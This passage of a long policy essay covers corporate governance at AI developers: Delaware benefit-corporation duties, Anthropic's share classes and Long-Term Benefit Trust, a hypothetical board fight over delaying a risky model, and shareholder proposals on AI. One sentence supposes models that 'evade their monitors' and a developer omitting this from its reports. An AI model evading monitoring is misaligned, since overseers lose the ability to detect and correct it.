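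The case was about money, and nobody sued to protect international students. No Delaware court appears to have decided a claim that a PBC neglected its public benefit, but Cook's reasoning would make such a claim hard to win. Releasing a dangerous model brings in revenue, so it is not waste. A board that has read the safety evaluations is informed, even if it disregards them. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reads the opinion as requiring plaintiffs to show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. If later courts take that literally, a shareholder who proves that a board ignored the public would still lose if the board had studied the sales forecast, and boards nearly always do. Cook may have meant only the more sensible rule that a complaint must address all three interests.

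Section 365(c) further protects directors by providing that owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A director with a fortune in Anthropic shares can therefore still count as disinterested when voting on a lucrative release. Unless a director has a conflict or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of the charter waiver that frees directors from paying damages. A plaintiff who won would therefore usually get a court order at best.

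The strongest case would be against directors who approved a release without looking at the safety team's report, or who had a side deal with the customer who wanted the release. Either would also be a breach of duty at an ordinary company.

### Reporting, and the stricter alternatives

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company need not publish the statement or use an outside benchmark unless its charter or bylaws require it. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, an AI developer could report how many people use its products for free and leave out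 how often its models evade their monitors.

Two other regimes with confusingly similar names have stricter measurement requirements. A certified B Corp has met the standards of B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance and can withdraw its certification. The certification is private and gives nobody a right to sue. A Delaware company can be a PBC without it, and Delaware does not check whether a PBC produces any public benefit.

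Many other states have followed the model benefit corporation act, with variations. The act requires a company to pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, and to publish an annual report assessing its performance against a third-party standard. It also creates the benefit enforcement proceeding, a lawsuit alleging that the company has failed to pursue its public benefit. The company itself, a director or holders of 2% of a class of shares can bring one, as can owners of 5% of a parent company and anyone else named in the company's articles or bylaws.

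The last category is the most interesting for AI because a developer could in principle let a safety organization sue it. Section 367 rules out that option in Delaware for suits over the balance. The extra scrutiny would be voluntary, though, and the model act offers no damages and gives the general public no rights.

### Entering and leaving

A new company becomes a PBC by including the required language in its first charter. An existing company does so by amending its charter, and a PBC can give up the status the same way. Delaware originally required 90% of the shares to approve a conversion and two thirds to approve an exit. It lowered the entry vote to two thirds in 2015. Section 363 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) covered both votes, along with appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders demand a court-determined cash price for their shares. Delaware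 abolished both special votes in 2020, so the ordinary majority rule for charter amendments now applies unless the company's charter requires a larger vote.

The easier vote encourages companies to try the form but makes it weak protection for their missions. Under the default rule, Anthropic's founders could approve an exit without any other shareholder's vote, because their special share also carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. But the board would have to propose the exit first, so the directors elected by the trust are the more serious obstacle.

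Section 363 now bars a nonprofit corporation without shareholders from merging with a PBC, so a charity like the OpenAI Foundation cannot merge with its own business.

Elon Musk's xAI is the only major AI developer known to have given up public benefit corporation status. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. According to that article, Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a public report. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, but the press did not report this until the following year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relied on CNBC's reporting and the company's state filings, noted that Musk was in litigation with OpenAI when xAI made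 the change.

xAI was a young private company with a dominant founder, so its exit says little about how a dispersed group of shareholders would vote. It does show that a company can abandon the form within about a year without the public noticing. A listed company could not do it so quietly, because it would have to tell its shareholders about a proposed charter amendment.

### What the two benefit clauses rule out

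Anthropic's clause describes an activity and how it should be done, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), while OpenAI's describes an outcome, that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Anthropic's wording applies to the models it sells today, and "maintenance" presumably includes looking after them once customers depend on them. Releasing a powerful model untested, or disabling a model's safeguards to save money, would be hard to reconcile with the clause. It is less clear that the clause supports giving up AI development altogether, though the board could argue that a responsible developer stops when it cannot make the next model safe.

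OpenAI's wording does not require the company to build anything. It could stop its own work and help a more careful rival, if that was the best way to make artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Selling exclusive control of such a system to one government or billionaire would contradict the clause on almost any reading, because of the word "all". But the clause has little to do with products well short of artificial general intelligence. It would not obviously rule out an addictive chatbot, particularly if the profits paid for research.

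Neither clause settles when to release a model that is both useful and dangerous. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, then put a model of the same class on general sale in June with safeguards. Gadinis (2026) quotes the founders' letter in the company's prospectus, which describes withholding its most capable model as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The restriction fits the benefit clause well, but an earlier release with weaker safeguards could probably have fitted it too, on the argument that defenders needed the model to find flaws in their software.

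Conduct that plainly contradicts a benefit clause is not automatically unlawful, because the benefit is only one of the interests directors must balance. OpenAI's charter makes an exception for safety and security decisions, which must be based on the mission alone.

Companies can also rewrite their public benefit clause. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original 2021 version, in which the company promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later version refers to long-term benefit, which arguably gives a cautious board better support, but the company could use the same procedure to adopt wording that gives such a board less support.

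### Permission, or more than permission

On a sceptical view, the form only permits directors to weigh the mission. Directors of ordinary corporations can already justify most safety measures as good for the company in the long run, so this permission adds fairly little. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection to constituency statutes also applies, since directors who depend on shareholders for their seats have little reason to use the permission.

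Defenders of the form point first to takeovers. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation, and that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. The *Airgas* case shows that an ordinary board can refuse a bid it honestly thinks is too low, so the form matters most when the price is clearly good but the buyer is unsuitable.

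MPower's case confirms that a board has this protection whether or not it uses it for the mission. Cook protected directors who handed control to two lenders, although there was no evidence of whether they had considered the students. Because section 365(b) treats such directors as having breached no duty, the shareholders' claim that the lenders had helped them breach their duty also failed. A buyer of an AI company would have the same protection, whether or not it had been careful.

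The form may also change how boards deliberate. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest. If an AI company did this, someone would have to write a paper on how a release affects the public, and a director could more easily object if the analysis was thin. But lawyers could also reduce the exercise to a standard paragraph.

The effect on hiring is harder to judge. Researchers who worry about AI might prefer an employer that has put its mission in its charter, and might leave if the mission were removed. The status would then constrain the company somewhat, in a way that courts do not. But the status is easy to adopt, so applicants can learn little from it about how a company will behave under pressure, and OpenAI's staff used their leverage in 2023 to bring back Altman.

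Investors have so far been willing to buy shares in PBCs. The software company Veeva became one in 2021, eight years after it listed, and the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are also listed PBCs, though all three are far smaller than Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might mark down Anthropic's shares because it is a PBC, but the shares sold for more than the expected range. Investors may believe, as Gadinis does, that banks and drugmakers will pay for a developer they can trust, in which case pursuing the mission also supports the share price for now. They may equally have concluded that the duty to balance will never cost them much.

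## Trusts and special shares meant to lock in a mission

The directors of a public benefit corporation may protect its mission, but they need the support of whoever elects them to keep their seats. Founders who want stronger protection can add a mission lock, a legal device that makes a company's purpose hard to change, even for its owners. Most of the common devices take away ordinary shareholders' power to choose directors or to sell the company, and a few also redirect the profits.

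### Ways to separate control from ownership

Courts traditionally refused to enforce a private trust without beneficiaries, because nobody could complain if the trustees misused the property. Charitable trusts were an exception because the attorney general could enforce them. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code now also allows trusts for other purposes. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design its trust, note in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the statute lets the trust's own documents name who may enforce it. When a purpose trust owns shares in a company, its trustees must use the votes to serve the stated purpose. The trust has only the power its shares carry, so a trust with 5% of the votes has little control over the company.

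A charter can solve that problem by creating a special class of shares. For example, it can give one class no claim on profits but the right to elect most of the directors, whatever the other shareholders want.

A golden share gives its holder less power. It is usually a single share with a veto over specified acts, such as selling the company or changing its purpose clause. The holder can block a sale to a reckless buyer but cannot choose a director or order another safety test. The British government made golden shares famous when it privatized state companies in the 1980s, and some founders now give one to a foundation.

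Under steward-ownership, people or bodies committed to the company's purpose control it and cannot sell that control for private gain, and most of the profits go back into the business or to a cause. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave all of its voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust and the other 98% to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes, and a separate body of businesspeople casts about 93% of the votes.

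Foundations control several large Danish companies by holding most of the votes, while the public owns most of the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the capital of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and about 77% of the votes. In 2025 the company's chair and six other independent directors stepped down after disagreeing with the foundation about who should be on the board. The dispute was commercial, but it shows how powerful the right to elect directors can be when its holder is willing to use it.

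Anthropic has similarly separated voting power from rights to profits, but it leaves most of the profits to investors. Before listing, it put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that can support nonprofits or advance its mission in other ways. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Each of the seven founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

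### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the public offering at about $81 billion. The total rises to nearly $120 billion with the underwriters' extra shares and a $26 billion private sale to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. Hardly any of the money raised bought influence over who runs the company.

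| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all shares) and Google (13.4%) | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
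| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to an activist fund that wanted Anthropic to move faster, the fund would share 49.9% of the vote with the other investors, because the founders' 50.1% does not shrink when the number of Class A shares grows.

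The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the new founders' share before the listing. A majority of the founders still in their joint company, or four if all seven remain, must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly 9% of Anthropic, so outside investors would probably decide the vote in a deadlock.

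Class F disappears once fewer than three founders have been left in the joint company for 90 days. The Class A shareholders would then elect three directors on their own. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's share, Class T, has no expiry date, so the trust would become the most powerful single party in the company. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of that share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to KSL.

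### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says the trust can block important decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. According to loops, the charter in force shortly before the listing required the company to warn the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop such a transfer, the trustees would have to act through the directors they had elected.

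The trustees' right to information is therefore important. Morley and his co-authors describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This right is much better than a shareholder's right to inspect board minutes, but the trustees have to know what to ask for, and a part-time trustee may not know that an evaluation of a model exists.

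In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It started with one director out of five and was to move up to three. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to fill four of seven seats in February 2026, well before the deadline, but it has been slow to use that right. Its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined in April. Jay Kreps, an earlier appointee of the trust, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on October 7. The trust's appointees therefore seem to have been an actual majority for only a few weeks in the spring.

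The empty seat left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so he could have decided a dispute that split the board along those lines.

Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats now requires an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

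### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND; Paul Christiano, who founded a nonprofit that studies AI alignment; and three leaders of charitable organizations, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed indefinitely. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock.

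The trustees must still consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments, and they give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires that committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the board, and Anthropic qualifies because of its independent trust's share. The company has used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, so she can learn in advance whom the trust wants to appoint.

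Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the original five trustees. Christiano is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The other trustees at the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's October appointment. The fifth seat was vacant.

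The trustees are distinguished, and Bernanke has made unpopular decisions in a crisis. But none of them made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus lists it first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In the trust's defence, the trustees' main job is to judge directors, and they can ask specialists about models, but they would find it harder to notice that a director was asking the wrong questions.

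The trust's known work consists mostly of appointments. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them in a statement from Anthropic with helping to appoint Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the company's board. The trust also appointed Narasimhan, and loops concludes by a process of elimination that it appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, so the trust had chosen everyone on the committee that matters most to its purpose. The trust also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It is not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed the company. That could mean that the company has behaved well, that disagreements stayed private or that the trustees are deferential.

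### How shareholders could override the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees, which Anthropic called a "failsafe".

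The majority required for the failsafe rose over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the main increase to November 2024. Before then, a 75% vote was one of two ways to invoke the failsafe. Afterwards, the general threshold was 85%, and holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock also had to agree, so outside investors could not remove the trust's powers against the founders' wishes.

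By early October 2026 the charter contained no such failsafe, so loops suspected that the unpublished trust agreement did. Mowshowitz read the prospectus later that month and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E, which, according to Popular AI, exists to vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz's summary does not give the required majority. If half of the employees' votes are enough, a popular chief executive could probably win them in a week, but if the threshold is close to the old 85%, a determined minority of safety researchers could protect the trust.

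Mowshowitz reads the trust as now well protected from investors but less well protected from insiders. That helps guard against Wall Street corrupting the company, but it does much less if the founders change their minds, or if they and their staff, most of whom own stock, convince themselves that the next release is safe.

A second private document, the voting agreement, might limit the trust further. Loops notes that the trust appears to be a party to it, and that it could oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On October 22 Bilanz still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed. The prospectus, filed four days later, explained how trustees are chosen and how long they serve. But an outsider would need both agreements to judge the trust properly, because they should show whether the trust has promised its votes to anyone, how a trustee can lose office early, and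 which shareholders may sue the trustees.

### Is the trust too weak or too strong?

Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to the externalities of AI, which may be unusually large. The outsiders harmed by them have no power over a company's directors, so Anthropic says it created "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no money at stake. This is a reasonable answer to Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection, because a majority of Anthropic's directors can now disappoint investors and keep their seats, as long as the trustees support them.

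The company and its lawyers also defend the failsafe, because nobody had tried this structure before and trustees who cannot be removed might be foolish or controlled by a faction. Morley and his colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. Rising thresholds are a sensible way to run such an experiment, since they allow mistakes to be fixed early and make changes harder as the technology becomes more dangerous. The founders' new role fits this reasoning less clearly. If they and the employees can now overrule the trust with less than the old supermajorities, overruling it has become easier just as the models have become powerful.

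Critics who think the trust is weak can also point to the rules on enforcement. According to its lawyers, the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust. These are the parties the trust is supposed to restrain, and they have much more reason to sue trustees for sacrificing too much profit than for letting a dangerous release go ahead. In a charitable trust, an attorney general would normally correct this imbalance. But the LTBT's purpose includes balancing its other aims with shareholders' financial interests, so it is probably not a charity, and no public official has a clear duty to supervise it.

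Shareholders with a right to enforce a trust can make the trustees follow its terms, but cannot substitute another policy. Trustees who honestly thought that a delay served humanity's long-term benefit would have a strong defence against a shareholder lawsuit.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, have the opposite concern, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper covered by Fortune (2026). Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, and the two sides ended up fighting in court over politics. According to Fortune, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever given guardians of a for-profit company's mission power over investors. It calls Ben & Jerry's a spectacular failure and says OpenAI has already melted down once.

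Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and they exclude companies that a foundation owns outright or controls with its own shares. That difference in ownership may be part of the explanation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation loses money if it mismanages Novo Nordisk, whereas Anthropic's trustees would lose none if they ruined Anthropic. Having no financial stake makes the trustees independent, but it also gives investors a fair reason to want a way to remove them.

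### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The directors elected by the trust want to delay its release for six months because of what the safety evaluations found. The founders think the risk is small and that a less careful rival will release a comparable model first.

The board would vote on whether to delay the release. If all four of the trust's seats are filled and the other three directors side with the founders, the board approves the delay by four votes to three. The chief executive has to comply, and the board can dismiss him if he refuses. If one of the trust's seats is empty, the vote is tied, and under the charter in force in early October, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release.

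After losing a board vote four to three, the founders would get little help from their special share, because it lets them replace only the three directors who already agree with them. They could also pass a shareholder resolution in favour of release, but in Delaware the board can treat it as advice.

The founders' best option is to go to the trustees, who can remove the directors they elected. Replacing one director would be enough to reverse the vote. The founders know more about the model than anyone else involved, and their staff prepare most of the information the trustees see. They could sincerely argue that the directors have misread the evaluations. The trustees could insist on seeing the evaluations themselves and hearing from the people who ran them. The delay stands if a majority of the trustees still support it.

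The founders might then ask the employees to help them override the trust. If this vote works like the old failsafe, it would change the trust's powers instead of reversing the decision, and the founders would still have to get a new majority onto the board. That could take weeks or months, and by then a six-month delay might be mostly over. It is hard to predict which side the employees would take. Many joined Anthropic because of its caution, but most would gain from the release. OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive against the board in 2023.

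A lawsuit would be less effective. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations protect directors who have studied the evaluations and have no conflict of interest. The company has the right to enforce the trust, but its board would have to authorize the suit, and the trust elects a majority of the board. Large shareholders could sue the trustees, but they would have to argue that delaying a dangerous model by six months departs from a purpose that refers to the long-term benefit of humanity.

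The directors would also face pressure that does not depend on anyone's votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. The money from the listing would cover a six-month delay without much difficulty, but several such delays could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for computing capacity it had already ordered. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

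The founders could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. Carrying out that threat would hurt their own interests. If they also left their joint company, and fewer than three of them remained in it for 90 days, their special share would disappear and the trust would become more powerful than before.

The founders could also be the more cautious side. They know more about AI than the trustees do, and several of them researched its dangers before starting Anthropic. If they wanted to delay a model and the directors chosen by the trust thought their fears were exaggerated, the board could order the release by the same four votes to three.

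## What shareholders can do about AI risk

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq would have almost no say in such a dispute. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes. Founders can also outvote everyone else at Alphabet and Meta, though not at Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. Shareholders without control can still put requests to a vote, and they can sue if a company misled them about its safety work.

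### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends its shareholders proxy materials, which describe the matters up for a vote and include a ballot. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, requires the company to include proposals from shareholders who meet certain conditions. They must have held at least $2,000 of its voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Someone who bought 302 Anthropic shares at the offer price could file a proposal from November 2027, provided the price does not fall.

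Companies may exclude a shareholder proposal on several grounds. The most important for AI is that the proposal concerns "ordinary business", such as which products to sell and when. Such a proposal can still go to a vote if it raises a significant policy issue and does not micromanage the company. A company could probably exclude a request to postpone a particular model, so shareholders mostly ask for reports or for changes in how the board oversees AI. A company may also exclude a request that it has already largely carried out, or one that won little support in recent votes.

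Most shareholder proposals are advisory because state law gives the board authority over the business, and companies can exclude proposals that are improper under state law. Shareholders can pass binding bylaws, but Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2008 that bylaws should govern how a board makes decisions, not dictate the decisions. A bylaw that required directors to read the safety evaluations before each release might be valid, but one that banned the release probably would not be. A board can lawfully ignore an advisory vote, though *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) notes that companies can feel pressure to take it seriously.

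### The SEC withdraws

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they would not object. In February 2025 the staff made exclusion easier by asking whether a policy issue was significant to the particular company rather than to society. The number of environmental and social proposals on ballots fell significantly that season, but the number about AI did not, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*.

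In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped judging most exclusions of shareholder proposals. They would still send a letter of no objection, but relied only on the company's word that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. They would still judge the argument that a proposal was improper under state law. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had suggested the month before that all advisory proposals might be improper under Delaware law. No company asked the staff to endorse that argument during the season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026), which ended the staff's replies altogether on August 14. Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal.

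Mondaq's *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals* warned that companies would face a greater risk of lawsuits without the SEC's review. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* reports that companies excluded fewer proposals in 2026 and that more shareholders sued over exclusions. But shareholders also filed about 20% fewer proposals, and companies disproportionately excluded new and revised ones, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. That pattern is bad for AI proposals, many of which are new.

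Amazon benefited most clearly. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals from its ballot in 2025. The SEC's staff agreed with Amazon on only five, and four of the twelve reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's statutory authority and has held back the development of state law. A coalition of investors had urged the SEC not to repeal the rule in an earlier petition, quoted by ESG Dive, that called shareholder voice "one of the few mechanisms" by which dispersed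 owners can hold managers to account. The proposal was still pending in early December. Experts interviewed for *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) said that litigation could pause a repeal, and some investors feared a race to the bottom between states.

Existing state law does not make companies print shareholders' proposals, and Texas now lets some companies restrict who can submit them. Under a 2025 statute, listed companies with a head office or a stock exchange listing in Texas can require a shareholder making a proposal to have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes for six months, and to solicit the holders of two thirds of the voting power. The $1 million minimum, which SpaceX has adopted, is 500 times the lowest federal one. Microsoft, by contrast, has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway (2026), in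 *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

### How AI proposals have fared

No proposal about AI at the companies in the table below has come close to passing. The results for Microsoft (2025) are from its December 2025 meeting, which belongs to the 2026 season. The last column shows estimated support excluding the founders' votes at Meta and all shares with extra votes at Alphabet.

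| Company | Request | In favour | Outside votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Assess whether its checks stop customers misusing its technology to violate human rights | 26.3% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | Not applicable |
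| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% (12.3% in 2025) | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% (9.9% in 2025) | 32.9% |
| Meta | Assess the use of chatbot conversations for advertising | 6.6% | 21.3% |
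| Amazon | Explain how it will meet climate goals despite AI data centers | 18.4% (20.1% in 2025) | Not applicable |
| Amazon | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.8% (2025) | Not applicable |
| Amazon | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | Not applicable |

In February 2024, 37.5% of Apple's shareholder votes supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI. A year later, shareholders rejected a request about its AI training data.

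The adjustment for founders' votes is simple. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 503,719,383 votes for the report on AI data and 4,446,931,952 against. Mark Zuckerberg had 3,418,879,127 votes, and Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* assumes that he cast them all against. That leaves 1,028,052,825 opposing votes from everyone else, so the share of outside votes in favour was:

$$\frac{503{,}719{,}383}{503{,}719{,}383 + 1{,}028{,}052{,}825} \approx 32.9\%$$

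The Alphabet figures, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), use much the same method but count abstentions in the total.

Zuckerberg's votes therefore cut the recorded support to about a third of its level among outside shareholders, but the request would have failed even without his votes. The same is true of the AI proposals at Alphabet. By contrast, requests to give every share one vote won an estimated 85% of outside votes at Meta and 96% at Alphabet, and failed only because of the founders' votes. Outside shareholders are willing to oppose these boards, but they have not done so over AI. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, may be an exception. One of the filers there says in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that 56% of non-insider investors backed a human rights assessment.

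Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has also fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. It thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. The requests differ from year to year, so the averages are only a rough guide to investors' views on AI. None of the proposals in the table deals specifically with a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a weapon.

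Founders' votes can also reduce a proposal's support enough for the company to exclude it later. Rule 14a-8 allows a company to exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in the past five years if the most recent vote was within the past three years and support was below 15%. The request about AI data received less than that at both Alphabet and Meta, so both could exclude it in 2027, even though about a third of outside votes supported it.

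### What large investors ask for

Most large investors prefer to talk to directors in private. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said it expects boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, explain their systems and manage the risks, including through testing. The asset management arm of Legal & General, a British insurer, asks for much the same. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis may recommend votes against directors whose poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, so harm only to other people does not trigger its policy.

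The Norwegian fund has sometimes gone further. For Microsoft's 2025 shareholder meeting, it announced that it would support a proposal for a report on data centers in countries with poor human rights records. According to GeekWire, the proposal dealt with an expansion in Saudi Arabia and the risk of state surveillance. It won more than 27% of the vote.

There is little evidence that shareholders' requests have changed how companies develop AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits a proposal for audit committee oversight with moving the company, because Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal. But a derivative suit over antitrust violations better explains the new committee, since Alphabet had agreed months earlier to set up such a committee as part of the settlement.

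Shareholder pressure may have had more effect at Microsoft. In September 2025 the company cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, a few months after shareholders asked it to examine misuse by customers. However, the Guardian had just exposed the unit's mass surveillance of Palestinians, and Microsoft employees were protesting, so it is hard to say how much the investors mattered. Shareholders are due to vote on the request again on December 8, 2026. The filers now hold more than $300 million of stock, up from $80 million a year earlier.

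### Should diversified investors want more caution?

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* lets directors ignore what else their shareholders own, but diversified investors can take their other holdings into account when they vote.

Take the six-month delay again, which costs a $100 billion company $2 billion and cuts the chance of a ruinous disaster by one percentage point. Suppose a fund owns 5% of that company and 5% of every other listed company, and that the disaster would cost the others $300 billion. The fund's share of the cost is $100 million. Its expected saving is:

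$$5\% \times 1\% \times (\$100\text{ billion} + \$300\text{ billion}) = \$200\text{ million}$$

An investor with the same stake in the AI company and no other shares would save only $50 million if the company waited, and would prefer that it release the model now. The fund would have a net gain of $100 million if the company waited.

The fund's manager, which casts its votes, would receive very little of that money. A manager that charges 0.05% of assets a year would earn an extra $50,000, and competing funds that did nothing would gain just as much for their own clients. It would be hard to pay for serious research into AI safety on that basis. Large managers typically have a few dozen people to oversee votes at thousands of companies, and they depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

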